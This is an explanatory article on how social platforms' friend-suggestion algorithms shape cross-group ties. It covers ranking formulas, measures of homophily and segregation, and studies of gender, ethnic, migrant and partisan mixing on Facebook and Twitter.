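# Friend suggestions and cross-group ties: how platform recommendations can reinforce or reduce segregation in social networks

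## How platforms suggest friends, and what a cross-group tie is

A friend suggestion is a social platform's recommendation that one user connect with another. Facebook and LinkedIn call theirs "People You May Know", and Twitter, now X, called its feature "Who to Follow". LinkedIn launched the first of these in 2006, initially as ads, which had the highest click rate in the site's history up to then, according to Kashmir Hill of Gizmodo, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Creepy Ten-Year History of Facebook's 'People You May Know' Feature*. Facebook launched its version later.

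Friend suggestions influence who connects with whom, and therefore how much social groups mix. A cross-group tie connects two people from different groups, such as a man and a woman, while an own-group tie connects two people from the same group. The label depends on the grouping, so a tie between two women of different ethnicity is an own-group tie by gender and a cross-group tie by ethnicity. Own-group ties can give people cohesion and a sense of belonging, but a shortage of cross-group ties has disadvantages. *Stronger together?* (2024), a modelling study of minorities in networks, lists lost access to opportunities as one of them, for example in the workplace, where recruitment often happens through personal contacts.

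### Mutual friendships and one-way follows

Every suggestion involves a viewer, who sees it, and a recommended member, who appears in it. On Facebook and LinkedIn, the viewer can only send a request, and no tie exists until the recommended member accepts. On Twitter, the viewer could follow an account without needing consent or expecting to be followed back.

Gupta, Goel and colleagues, who described Twitter's system in *WTF* (2013), thought one-way following made the network an "interest graph" rather than a social one, because people mostly followed others out of interest in a subject. One-way following also changes how one counts cross-group ties. A friendship between a man and a woman is one tie, but women following men and men following women are separate flows, and one can be large while the other is small.

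Twitter launched Who to Follow in the summer of 2010. Its main algorithm took a random walk along follow links, starting from the user, to find about 500 accounts close to that user, called the "circle of trust". It then scored the accounts that those 500 followed. Twitter blended the output of roughly 20 algorithms and stored about 100 suggestions per user. X, formerly Twitter, still follows the same broad steps, according to its help page *Account Recommendations*. It gathers candidates, blends and filters them, then ranks them by how likely the user is to follow and engage with them.

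### From the candidate pool to the reply

Bea, the viewer in this example, has two friends, Ana and Cleo, on a platform with mutual friendships. Ana has two other friends, Dan and Finn.

Examining every possible pair among hundreds of millions of users would take too much computation, so the platform first gathers a pool of candidates for Bea. The traditional candidates are friends of friends, here Dan and Finn. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, a public explanation last updated in December 2024, the pool also includes people who belong to the same groups as the viewer, and uploaded contacts are among the signals for ranking. Facebook's launch note also mentioned education and work. LinkedIn uses shared connections, profile information and address books that members import from email and phones, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection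 suggestion algorithm*.

Snapchat once relied mainly on friends of friends for its suggestions, but *GiGL* (2025), which describes the company's software for learning from networks, puts a newer method first among its sources of candidates. The software gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that places people with similar connections and behaviour near one another, and then retrieves the closest users. Searching around the viewer's own position gave too narrow a set of candidates, so Snapchat now searches around the positions of the viewer's friends, which widened the pool and produced more new friendships. Whatever the method, a person who never enters the pool cannot be suggested.

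Next, a model predicts what will happen if the platform shows each candidate to Bea. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) gives the most detailed recent description of a working system, the one used by the Russian network VK, which has 194 million users and 28 billion friendship links. The engineers trained a graph neural network, a model that builds its description of a person partly from the descriptions of that person's friends and of their friends in turn. They trained it on 1.4 billion past suggestions, counting each as a success if a friend addition followed and as a failure if the viewer did nothing or hid the suggestion.

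The model takes each person's gender, age and number of friends as direct inputs, but these added little to its accuracy. The engineers measured how often the model ranked a suggestion that a viewer took up above one that the same viewer passed over, where 0.5 is chance. The three inputs alone scored 0.524, a learned representation of each user's place in the network scored 0.600, and the two together scored 0.628. However, a person's place in the network can itself reveal gender or ethnicity if friends tend to share them.

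VK's model estimates the chance that a tie forms once the platform has suggested it, which is different from the chance that two people would have become friends unprompted. In *Who Should I Follow?* (2011, though the publisher's archive now dates it 2021), Brzozowski and Romero offered suggestions to users of a one-way network and found that people respond to prompts very differently from how they add contacts on their own.

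Mutual friendship makes the prediction harder, since two people have to agree. Meta predicts separately how likely the viewer is to send a request and how likely the other person is to accept it. Signals for the reply include how many requests the recommended member has pending and how many that person has accepted before. LinkedIn combined its predictions in a single formula, which Acharya, Gao and colleagues published in *Optimizing for Member Value in an Edge Building Marketplace* (2023):

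Score = pInvite × [1 + pAccept × (α + β × vEdge)]

Here pInvite is the probability that the viewer sends an invitation, pAccept is the probability that the recommended member accepts it, and vEdge is the predicted value of the tie once it exists. The paper used weights of α = 1.0 and β = 2.8, which came from live experiments. In an invented example, Bea has a 12 percent chance of inviting Dan, who has many requests waiting and a 20 percent chance of accepting. She has a 10 percent chance of inviting Finn, who has a 50 percent chance of accepting. If both ties have a predicted value of 0.5, Dan scores 0.18 and Finn 0.22, so Finn is listed first even though Bea is slightly more likely to invite Dan. A formula like this depends on calibration, meaning that among pairs with a predicted 10 percent chance of connecting, about 10 percent connect.

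LinkedIn has since rebuilt the system around the formula. InfoQ's *LinkedIn's Migration Journey to Serve Billions of Users* (2025) reports on a talk by LinkedIn engineering manager Nishant Lakshmikanth. The old system computed suggestions in advance for every member, including those who never logged in. The new one finds and scores candidates when a member visits, and still scores each pair from both the sender's and the recipient's side.

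The platform then sorts the pool by score, applies its filters and shows the top of the list. VK shows its suggestions in a sidebar, on a dedicated page and during sign-up. *Prefer2SD* (2025) describes how the developers of an online game narrow millions of players to fewer than ten suggestions per person. The developers also reported that their system tends to suggest players with similar behaviour and interests. Small differences in score matter a great deal near the cut-off, because a candidate just below it may get no attention.

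Bea sends Finn a request, and Finn accepts or ignores it. The acceptance rate is the share of requests that receivers accept. The platform logs each outcome and uses the log to train the next version of the model. Acharya and colleagues saw a risk in this loop at LinkedIn. Active members generate most of the data, so models trained on it favour ties among active members, who then receive even more invitations. Early versions of the ranking were designed mainly to suit the viewer, and most viewers saw the same popular people.

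### How many ties begin with a suggestion

The figure people cite most often comes from LinkedIn's 2012 conference presentation *(A Few) Key Lessons Learned Building Recommender Systems For Large-scale Social Networks*, which credited People You May Know with more than 50 percent of connections. The site had about 175 million members then. The slide gives no time period or counting method.

Twitter's share was much smaller. Goel, Gupta and colleagues (2015) reported in *The Who-To-Follow System at Twitter* that the feature directly produced more than one-eighth of all new connections. Part of the gap may exist because Twitter users could also find accounts to follow in posts that others shared, but the two companies may also have counted differently.

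More recent figures come from Bluesky, a Twitter-like network where any user can assemble a "starter pack" of accounts that others can follow all at once. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) traced more than 40 percent of all follows on the site to starter packs in December 2024, and *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) cites a peak of 43 percent of daily follows. Nearly 94 percent of the follows made through packs were still in place at the end of 2024. A fifth of the packs accounted for 97 percent of these follows. Users rather than a ranking algorithm chose the accounts, so the figures don't directly measure the effect of People You May Know, but they are good evidence that prompts can supply a large part of a young network's ties.

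These shares include every tie that followed a suggestion, even if the two people would have found each other through search the next day. LinkedIn raised the same concern about its experiments in its 2012 presentation, listing "cannibalization" among the pitfalls and asking whether a gain was real or "zero-sum". Experiments on better ranking do not settle whether suggestions add ties that would not have formed otherwise, either. When VK added its new model to the existing ranking in a two-week test, friend additions from suggestions rose by 16 percent, and the number of people who added a suggested friend rose by 11.5 percent. The reported results do not include how many friendships people formed by other routes during the test.

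### Homophily and triadic closure

Homophily is the tendency of ties to join similar people more often than chance would. Triadic closure is the tendency of two people with a common friend to become friends. Bea's network shows both. It has ten people: three women, Ana, Bea and Cleo, and seven men, Dan, Ed, Finn, Gus, Hal, Ian and Jon. They have 13 ties:

- Ana, Bea and Cleo are all friends with one another (3 ties).
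- Ana is friends with Dan and Finn (2 ties).
- Dan is friends with Ed, Finn, Gus and Hal (4 ties).
- Ed is friends with Finn, Hal, Ian and Jon (4 ties).

Three women and seven men make 45 possible pairs, 21 of which join a woman and a man. If ties formed at random, about 47 percent of them would be cross-group ties. In fact, 2 of the 13 ties (15 percent) are cross-group, so the network shows strong homophily by gender. These numbers don't show whether the women prefer each other's company or have just had few chances to meet the men.

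Under triadic closure, we would expect Bea and Finn to become friends because both know Ana. A friend-of-friend suggestion deliberately encourages this by showing Bea Finn's name. Such suggestions can produce either within-group or cross-group ties. Ana has both male and female friends, so suggestions through her can connect a woman with a man, whereas suggestions through Ed, whose friends are all men, can only connect men with other men.

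Platforms use both patterns. Their public explanations of suggestions usually mention shared connections and common interests, which *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026) matches to triadic closure and homophily respectively. In a 2011 experiment on one network, Brzozowski and Romero found that suggestions based on certain kinds of closure clearly outperformed those based on similarity, and that sharing an audience with someone was a surprisingly strong reason to follow them. The 2026 VK results point the same way, with network position performing far better than profile information.

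### Mixing and visibility

Friend suggestions can improve mixing while harming visibility, or the reverse. People often confuse these two outcomes when they ask whether suggestions are good for a minority. Mixing is the extent to which ties cross group lines, and its simplest measure is the share of ties that do. Visibility is how well represented a group is among the most connected or most recommended people.

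Before Ana knew Bea and Cleo, the ten people had 11 ties. The platform finds Bea and Cleo in Ana's phone contacts and suggests them to her, and she becomes friends with both, which gives the 13-tie network above. The platform then suggests Finn to Bea and Cleo as a friend of Ana's. Both send him requests, and he accepts.

| Moment | Ties | Cross-group ties | Three most connected people |
|---|---|---|---|
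| Before any suggestion | 11 | 2 (18%) | Dan (5), Ed (5), Finn (3) |
| After Ana befriends Bea and Cleo | 13 | 2 (15%) | Dan (5), Ed (5), Ana (4) |
| After Finn befriends Bea and Cleo | 15 | 4 (27%) | Dan (5), Ed (5), Finn (5) |

The first round of suggestions made the network less mixed and put a woman among the three most connected people. In the second round, Bea and Cleo each became friends with the same man, which raised the cross-group share of ties from 15 to 27 percent and pushed the woman out of the top three again. No woman lost a friend in either round, and women's share of all friendships, counting both ends of each tie, rose slightly in the second, from 31 to 33 percent.

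This matters most where prominence has consequences, for instance where recruiters look first at the best-connected people. It also means that an operator who tracks only the share of cross-group ties would see only progress in the second round.

The effect of own-group ties also depends on the size of the group. *Stronger together?* modeled networks with different degrees of homophily and different minority sizes. When the minority was below 25 percent of the network, more own-group ties among its members made them less visible, which the paper calls the "homophily trap". The women in the example are 30 percent of their network, just above that threshold, and own-group ties did help Ana. Ten people are far too few to test the threshold, and the same kind of suggestion might well have the opposite result for a minority of 10 percent.

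## Measuring gender and ethnic gaps in online networks

The share of ties that cross group lines depends on group sizes as well as on whom people befriend, so anyone comparing two countries, or one platform in different years, has to separate these influences. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this. In *Homophily in Complex Networks*, Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) list sixteen measures for ties between two people, which can give conflicting results for the same network.

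### One network, several measures

In an invented network of 100 people, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B, and each person has 10 friends, which makes 500 ties. Of these, 290 join two members of A, 90 join two members of B, and 120 join one member of each group.

The raw cross-group share is 24 percent (120 of 500 ties). If ties formed at random, about 42 percent would be cross-group, since 2,100 of the 4,950 possible pairs join the two groups. The network has a little over half as many cross-group ties as expected by chance.

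Without that baseline, the raw share can rank networks in the wrong order. In a network split 90 to 10, only 18 percent of ties would cross groups by chance. Such a network with an 18 percent share would have no homophily, but it would still look more segregated than the 24 percent network above.

The E-I index has the same weakness. It subtracts own-group ties from cross-group ties and divides by the total, so it runs from −1, where every tie is own-group, to +1, where every tie is cross-group. Saxena and colleagues warn that a score of zero does not mean random mixing. In a network split 70/30 between two groups, random ties would score about −0.15.

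The sociologist James Coleman published a measure in 1958 that builds the baseline in:

Coleman index = (H − w) / (1 − w)

The index is (H − w) / (1 − w), where H is the share of a group's friendships that stay inside the group and w is the group's share of the population. It is 0 when own-group friendships are as common as chance predicts and 1 when the group has no outside friends. If H is smaller than w, the divisor is w instead, so −1 means the group has no own-group friendships.

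Each group has its own index. Members of A have 700 friendships in total, counting a friendship between two members once for each, and 580 of these (83 percent) are with other members of A. The index for A is (0.83 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 0.43. Members of B have 300 friendships, 180 of them (60 percent) inside the group, so the index for B is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.70, which is also 0.43. Group A looks far more closed by its own-group share, but group B looks more closed relative to its size, because its own-group share is double its population share. On the index, both groups are 43 percent of the way from chance to complete separation.

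Another measure, the Cross-Gender Friending Ratio, compares men's friends with women's friends directly:

Cross-Gender Friending Ratio = average share of women among men's friends / average share of women among women's friends

The ratio divides the share of women among men's friends by the share of women among women's friends, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. Women are 17 percent of men's friends and 60 percent of women's friends, so the ratio is 0.29.

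### When one group has more friends

A gap can appear even when people ignore group in choosing friends, because members of different groups often have different numbers of friends. Suppose the 70 members of A now have 12 friends each, the 30 members of B have 7 each, and everyone makes friends without regard to group. Members of B hold 210 of the 1,050 friendships (again counting both ends), or 20 percent. So on average 20 percent of anyone's friends belong to B, although B makes up 30 percent of the population.

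| Measure | Network with homophily, 10 friends each | No homophily, but A has more friends | Value expected if groups play no role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group share of ties | 24% | 32% | 42% |
| Coleman index for A | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Coleman index for B | 0.43 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Cross-Gender Friending Ratio | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1 |

An analyst using only the Coleman index would wrongly conclude that A's members keep to themselves while B's members seek out A. The friending ratio is correctly 1, because it compares the make-up of two sets of friends and does not use the population share. Defining w as a group's share of friendships instead of its share of people corrects the Coleman index. For B, H and w are then both 20 percent, so the index is zero.

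However, this correction can hide part of the gap. If members of B have fewer friends because others turn down their requests, that shortage is itself part of the gap. It's safer to report the measure both with and without the correction.

The friending ratio has its own weakness, in that its value changes with group size whenever there is some homophily. With the Coleman index held at 0.43 and the number of friends equal, the ratio is 0.29 when women are 30 percent of the network, 0.40 when they are 50 percent, and 0.48 when they are 70 percent. A low ratio can therefore partly reflect a small share of women on the platform.

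### Gender gaps on Facebook

The largest study of gender mixing uses this ratio. In *Cross-Gender Social Ties Around the World* (2025), Bailey, Johnston and colleagues analysed 1.38 trillion ties among 1.8 billion Facebook users in nearly 200 countries and territories. They used self-reported gender and included people aged 18 to 65 who had used the platform in the 30 days before January 9, 2025. To focus on active users, they dropped the quarter of each country's users with the fewest friends.

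The researchers ranked each person's friends from strongest to weakest tie with a model that Facebook built. They then calculated the ratio for a person's closest friend, the closest two, and so on up to the closest 300, counting only friends in the same country. Each person's share of female friends counts equally in the average, however many friends they have.

Among their 200 closest ties, the average man in India has 34.5 percent as many female friends as the average woman. In Kenya the figure is 82.8 percent. Women may well be a smaller share of Facebook users in India than in Kenya, so the group-size effect described above could explain some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The paper describes the ratio as controlling for each gender's share of users, but this is fully true only when the ratio is 1, and partly true when it is lower.

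Gender mixing also varies with the closeness of the tie. The researchers plotted the United States, India, France and Kenya, and in all four the ratio was below 1 at every number of friends. The very closest ties were generally the most mixed, perhaps because many of them are relatives. Segregation was strongest within roughly the top 25 friends, and from there the networks became more mixed as the researchers counted more distant friends, with the largest change in Kenya and the smallest in India. A platform that measures its gap only among close friends may therefore get quite a different result from one that counts everyone on the friend list.

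About 49 percent of the variation in cross-gender friendship between the world's regions lies within countries, so national averages miss it. Central America has higher rates of cross-gender friendship than the United States and Canada. Germany, France and Czechia have relatively high rates for Europe, while Turkey and the Balkans have lower ones. Such friendships are rarer in much of South Asia, except in Nepal and Bhutan. Within the United States, Bailey and colleagues found fewer cross-gender friendships in areas with higher incomes, a larger White population share and more religious congregations per person.

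To check that the ratio reflects more than how people use Facebook, the researchers compared it with the gap between men's and women's labour-force participation in the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index. Cross-gender friendships were rarer in countries with wider participation gaps (a correlation of −0.75). Within countries, support for treating men and women equally was greater in places with more cross-gender friendships. These results are good evidence that the ratio reflects real relations between men and women. They don't show whether work leads to cross-gender friendships, such friendships help women into work, or law and custom shape both.

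The ratio covers only ties between Facebook users, and the researchers warn that this complicates comparisons of absolute numbers between regions where different kinds of people join. Two of the five authors work for Meta, and outsiders cannot inspect the model that ranks the ties. Home locations are estimates based on signals such as platform activity and internet addresses. Anyone can download the regional ratios through Meta's *Cross-Gender Social Ties*, but they combine friendships that began with a suggestion and friendships that didn't, so the ratios alone cannot show what the suggestions contributed.

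### Inferring ethnicity from names

Gender is easier to measure than ethnicity because most users enter it. Platforms often lack data on ethnicity for practical, legal or political reasons, and Facebook did not explicitly collect it in 2010. In *ePluribus* (2010), Chang, Rosenn and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, estimated ethnicity from names.

They started with a US Census Bureau table of the ethnic make-up of common surnames. Some surnames strongly indicate ethnicity. For example, 98.1 percent of people named Yoder are White, 98.2 percent of people named Zhang are Asian or Pacific Islander, and 89.9 percent of people named Washington are Black. Other groups have no distinctive surnames. The strongest indicator for American Indians and Alaska Natives was Lowery, but only 4.4 percent of people with that name belong to the group. The team therefore left out this group and people of two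 or more races, and kept four groups: White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander.

The census table describes the whole country, but Facebook's users were not a random sample of it. If Asian people are overrepresented on a platform, a user named Lee is more likely to be Asian than the table implies. The team's model therefore estimated the ethnic mix of the users and each user's ethnicity together, so each name affected the estimates for everyone else. It also learned which first names are associated with each group.

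The team tested the model on 77,954 Myspace profiles whose owners had stated their ethnicity. The model's estimate of the overall ethnic mix was much closer to the stated one than a simple sum of the census percentages, which counted too many White people and too few Black and Asian people. Adding first names improved the estimate, mostly by separating White from Black users. The profiles came from searches for particular ethnicities, so they were not representative of Myspace users, and the team wrote that representative data of this kind were impossible to obtain.

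Chang and colleagues then compared the number of friendships between each pair of groups with the number expected if people ignored ethnicity. Minority users had more friendships within their own group than expected, and friendships between groups were generally rarer than expected. Romantic relationships showed the same pattern. The paper presents these results as shaded grids, so it gives no index that could be compared with later studies.

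The team also looked at who sent the friend request. White users were the most likely to initiate friendships with other groups, and Asian and Pacific Islander users the least. The team thought this helped explain why some groups were more insular. However, the scale for this result runs only from 48 to 52 percent, and differences that small cannot account for much segregation.

### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

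Chang and colleagues noted as a caveat that names are a noisy signal, but had not modelled how the error carried through their calculations. The 100-person network with 10 friends each illustrates the general effect. Suppose a method labels 10 percent of each group wrongly, at random. About 34 people now carry the label B instead of 30. Some own-group ties look like cross-group ties and a smaller number go the other way, so the measured cross-group share rises from 24 to 33 percent. The share expected by chance is now 45 percent, and the Coleman index falls from 0.43 to 0.26, a drop of two-fifths.

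The Facebook team's way of counting ties probably had a similar effect. The model gave each person a probability of belonging to each group, and the team multiplied the probabilities of the two friends. If two friends each have a 60 percent chance of being White and a 40 percent chance of being Black, this method counts 48 percent of their tie as a White-Black friendship and 52 percent as a same-group one. Friends with ambiguous names may well belong to the same group more often than that. The homophily the team found is therefore more likely to be an underestimate than an artifact of the method.

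Errors that are not random can instead make a network appear more divided than it is. For example, someone with a Black parent and a White parent may have both a name that the model classifies as White and an unusually mixed circle of friends. Labelling such people White would count some of their cross-group ties as own-group ones.

A more serious problem arises if the labels come from the network itself. The 2010 study found that the average ethnicity of a person's friends closely matched the estimate from that person's name, particularly for people with hundreds of friends, and suggested that friendships could improve future predictions. They probably could, but using those labels to measure segregation would be circular. A person with mostly White friends would be labeled White because of those friends, and the same friendships would then count as evidence of homophily.

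### Majority teenagers and recent migrants

Online networks include much larger circles of weaker ties. *Sources of Segregation in Social Networks* (2017), by Bas Hofstra and three co-authors, measured ethnic and gender segregation in the Facebook networks of about 2,800 Dutch adolescents, who together had more than a million friends. Hofstra's own summary, *Segregation in Social Networks on Facebook*, reports that people with ample opportunity to befriend similar others, such as members of the ethnic majority, had highly segregated networks. Schools, neighbourhoods and associations strongly influenced who became friends, and where these were segregated, the Facebook networks were too.

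A majority member's friends will be mostly from the majority even under random mixing, as group A's were above. So it matters whether a finding about majorities uses the raw share of same-group friends or a share corrected for group size. The raw share is the relevant number for studying whom Dutch teenagers hear from, but it is misleading as a measure of whether they avoid other groups.

Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Integration of International Migrants*, identified about 350,000 Syrian migrants and 18 million German natives among Facebook users active in October 2021. They counted people living in Germany as Syrian migrants if they had listed a hometown or high school in Syria, or if Facebook had previously placed their home there. They identified German natives from profile information, location history and use of the German language.

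On average, a Syrian user had 5 local German friends and 15 local Syrian friends, where local means in the same or a neighbouring county. Half of the Syrian users had at most one local German friend, while the top tenth had 13 or more. About 94 percent of the Germans had no local Syrian friend. Germans with three or fewer Syrian friends accounted for 71 percent of the friendships and those with more than 50 for only 1.6 percent, so most of the friendships did not come from a few very active helpers.

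In this case, too, who sends the request explains almost nothing. Syrians had sent it in 50.01 percent of their friendships with local Germans.

These averages are enough for a rough Coleman index, treating the two samples as a single national pool. Syrians are 1.9 percent of the pool, and 75 percent of their local friends within it are Syrian, which gives an index of 0.74. For Germans the index is 0.96, because 99.9 percent of their local friends in the pool are German when chance would give 98.1 percent. Germans appear much more closed than Syrians because the average German in the data has about 123 local friends from the two groups, while the average Syrian has 20. When w is the share of friendships instead of the share of people, both indices are roughly three-quarters. These figures are approximate because the pool ignores where in Germany people live, but they show that unequal numbers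 of friends affect the index in a real network as well as in the invented one.

The researchers checked their labels more thoroughly than most. They compared the Syrian sample with official statistics by county, age and gender, and the population shares had a correlation of 0.97. Women were 32 percent of the sample but 40 percent of the official count, which probably raises the average number of local German friends, since men had more of them than women did. In a survey of 3,413 of the Syrian users, those with one standard deviation more local German friends were about 22 percent more likely to have visited a German's home by invitation in the past year, so the online ties correspond to contact in person.

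The friend counts are incomplete, despite the good match on population shares. The definition of a German native was strict, and the sample included only about a third of adult natives. The researchers estimate that if that third were a random selection, the average Syrian would have about 15 German friends instead of 5. In a separate 2016 survey of refugees, Syrians reported regular contact with an average of 6.2 Germans. The counts also omit Syrians outside the sample, so it's hard to know how far the true ratio of German to Syrian friends differs from one to three.

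A national average can hide large differences between counties. In the same data, the average Syrian had 7.9 local German friends in a county at the 90th percentile, compared with 3.9 in a county at the 10th. The number of friends also rises with time since arrival. Counting German friends anywhere in the country, Syrians who arrived in 2015 or 2016 had an average of 1.4 after their first three months and 7.3 three years later. A platform with many recent arrivals will therefore show a wider gap than one with long-settled migrants, even if both groups make friends at the same pace.

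### Online networks compared with offline life

A gap on a platform may be large compared with chance and still be smaller than the gap in the places where people live and work. Offline segregation is considerable. In *Segregation in Social Networks Based on Acquaintanceship and Trust*, DiPrete, Gelman and colleagues (2011) used the 2006 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to compare people's core ties with their wider acquaintances. They had reason to hope that acquaintances would bridge social groups more often than core ties, but the data did not support this.

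Among American teenagers, gender divides friendships much more than race does, at least in mostly White communities. *Strong and weak tie homophily in adolescent friendship networks* covered 153 adolescent networks. After controlling for other features of the networks, same-gender friendships were 3.75 times as likely as cross-gender ones, while same-race friendships were about 1.14 times as likely as cross-race ones. On average, about 15 percent of the adolescents belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and the race effect might differ in size in a more diverse sample.

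Surveys and friend lists measure different things, so a direct comparison requires online and offline data on the same people. Such data exist for political party. Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, linked nearly a million American voters to their Twitter accounts by first name, last name and city, keeping only unique matches.

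For offline life, the researchers took each voter's 1,000 nearest neighbours and calculated the share who belonged to the voter's own party, following the method that Brown and Enos (2021), in *The measurement of partisan sorting for 180 million voters*, had developed. Thirty states and Washington, D.C. record party when people register. Elsewhere, the researchers used a statistical estimate of each neighbour's party. For Twitter, they looked at the accounts that each voter followed in February 2023 and estimated the politics of those accounts from the politicians and political organisations that they in turn followed. This gave an own-party share for both settings:

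| | Own-party share among neighbours | Own-party share among accounts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, median | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Republicans, median | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Democrats, 90th percentile | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Republicans, 90th percentile | 0.77 | 0.88 |

At the median, both parties' Twitter networks were more mixed than their neighbourhoods, but only by five or six points. Republicans' most one-sided Twitter networks, however, were more uniform than their most one-sided neighbourhoods. Republicans over 60 were the only demographic group more isolated online than offline overall. People with mixed neighbourhoods also tended to have mixed Twitter networks, which fits Hofstra's finding that Facebook friendships follow the places people belong to.

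These are raw own-group shares, so they again depend on group size. The matched Twitter users were 47 percent Democrats, compared with 35 percent in a national election survey. If the accounts available to follow also leaned Democratic, the result for Democrats is stronger, because their networks were more mixed than their neighbourhoods even though the pool favoured their own party. The result for Republicans is weaker. If, for example, Republicans were 50 percent of potential neighbours and 40 percent of the accounts available to follow, the medians would give a Coleman index of 0.14 offline and 0.18 online, making Republicans slightly more segregated on Twitter. I made up those two pool shares, but they are plausible enough that I trust the median result more for Democrats than for Republicans.

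Neighbours are only a stand-in for friends, but when the researchers surveyed 2,270 people, the party mix among respondents' neighbours closely tracked the mix among their acquaintances and co-workers. The Twitter measure counts accounts with middling scores towards neither party, which lowers the own-party share online. The researchers acknowledge that they had to assume a given share, such as 0.33, means the same amount of contact online and offline.

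Other work reaches a similar conclusion about political party. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* (2024) compared how often residents of different US counties are in the same place, how likely they are to be Facebook friends, and how close together they live. Physical spaces were more politically segregated than online networks, according to PsyPost's *real world social ties outweigh online networks in predicting of voting patterns*. However, counties vary enormously in size, and Brown, Ventura and colleagues argue in *Offline partisan segregation exceeds online echo chambers in the United States*, a later version of their paper, that their data on individuals avoid the distortion this causes.

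Newer research also uses Facebook ties to improve offline measures. Diemer, Regan and Tang (2026) built an index of social isolation for the 75 largest US metropolitan areas. The index combines residential isolation with the isolation of people's social connections across the city. They used published data on ties between ZIP code areas, so they didn't need to label individual users. However, area data don't show which residents of a mixed neighbourhood have friends elsewhere, so we can't tell whether those friendships add to the mixing.

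The Twitter data cover a single platform just after Elon Musk bought it. Follows are one-way, so a voter can follow a politician from the other party without any relationship forming. Party also differs from gender and ethnicity, and people can change it. Even for party, a network more mixed than the neighbourhood could still be less mixed than it would have been without Who to Follow.

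## Finding where a gap comes from: opportunity, preference or the suggestions

A low cross-group share can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy. People may rarely meet members of the other group, or they may meet them and still choose their own group. Receivers may refuse requests from the other group, or the platform may show viewers few of its members. An operator can begin to separate these causes using logs the platform already keeps. The logs let the operator follow pairs of people from the candidate pool to the reply and calculate the cross-group share at each stage.

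### A funnel from the pool to the reply

On a hypothetical platform, 70 percent of users belong to group A and 30 percent to group B, so 42 percent of all possible pairs are cross-group. In one week, the system gathers 100,000 viewer-candidate pairs and shows 10,000 of them as suggestions. Viewers send 1,000 requests, and recipients accept 491.

| Stage | Cross-group pairs | Own-group pairs | Cross-group share | Relative rate for cross-group pairs |
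|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible pairs | | | 42% | |
| Candidate pool | 34,000 | 66,000 | 34% | 0.71 |
| Shown | 1,900 | 8,100 | 19% | 0.46 |
| Requested | 180 | 820 | 18% | 0.94 |
| Accepted | 81 | 410 | 16% | 0.90 |

The last column gives the chance that a cross-group pair gets through a stage, divided by the chance for an own-group pair. The largest relative loss of cross-group pairs is in the ranking step, where the system decides which candidates to show. There, 5.6 percent of cross-group pairs and 12.3 percent of own-group pairs get through, a ratio of 0.46. If ranking had let both through at the same rate and nothing else had changed, 30 percent of the new ties would have been cross-group instead of 16 percent. Equal rates in the candidate pool alone would have raised the share to 22 percent, and equal rates in the requests or the replies alone would have raised it to 17 or 18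 percent.

Relative rates are a better guide than the fall in the cross-group share. A stage that halves the number of cross-group pairs takes 15 points off a share of 40 percent but fewer than 5 points off a share of 10 percent, so the fall in share can understate the effect of a late stage, when the share is already low. The operator should also run the funnel separately for each group of viewers. By chance, 30 percent of an A viewer's candidates would be cross-group, compared with 70 percent of a B viewer's, and an average can hide a large loss for one group.

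A loss at one stage can be caused at another. If people have ignored or refused cross-group suggestions in the past, the ranker learns to leave out all but the most promising of these pairs. Requests and replies then look almost neutral, as they do in the table, even though people's choices caused the loss at the ranking stage. The logs can't show whether this happened, because they record outcomes only for pairs that the system suggested.

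One test is to show a small number of viewers a random draw from their candidate pools. Suppose these random suggestions lead to a tie 20 percent less often when they cross group lines. That difference could explain why ranking cut the relative rate to 0.46, because showing only the top candidates magnifies it. For example, suppose the true chances of a tie form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of each group's candidates within a factor of 1.7 of that group's middle candidate. A perfectly accurate ranker that showed only the top tenth of the pool would then produce a ratio of about 0.46. If random suggestions instead led to ties equally often within and across groups, and the chances of a tie were equally spread out in both, the ranker would be the source of the gap.

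### Meeting opportunities and friending choices

The candidate pool partly reflects whom people meet offline, since platforms draw on schools, workplaces and phone contacts. The strongest evidence on how much friendships depend on whom people meet, compared with whom they choose, concerns class. In *Social capital II*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) studied 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44, equal to 82 percent of the population of that age. They ranked people by an index of indicators such as education and neighbourhood income, and split them at the median into a richer and a poorer half. They then assigned friendships to the places where they had probably formed: high schools, colleges, workplaces, neighbourhoods, and religious and recreational groups.

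This let them separate two quantities. Meeting opportunities, which they call "exposure", are the share of richer people in the groups a person belongs to. Friending bias measures what happens within a group:

Friending bias = 1 − (share of richer people among friends made in the group / share of richer people in the group)

In a school where half the pupils are richer, a poorer pupil has a friending bias of 0.2 if 40 percent of their friends are richer. Because richer people make more friends in total, Chetty and colleagues would expect a bias of −0.11, rather than zero, if people had no tendency to befriend their own class.

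On average, richer people make up about 42 percent of a poorer person's friends and 77 percent of a richer person's. The researchers calculated that 12 percent of this gap would close if poorer people made friends in the same mix of settings as richer people, for example more often in college. If they also had the same opportunities to meet richer people in those settings, 54 percent of the gap would close. Friending bias accounts for the other 46 percent, so almost half of the gap would remain even if schools and neighbourhoods were perfectly mixed.

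The split depends partly on which factor is equalised first, because the factors multiply. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that equalising friending bias first would attribute only about a third of the gap to it. The split also depends on which gap is being explained. Between the ZIP codes where poorer residents have the most and the fewest richer friends, differences in meeting opportunities explain 73 percent of the gap and friending bias only 16 percent. A platform could therefore find that meeting opportunities explain most of the difference between two cities, and that friending bias explains much more of the difference between two groups in the same city.

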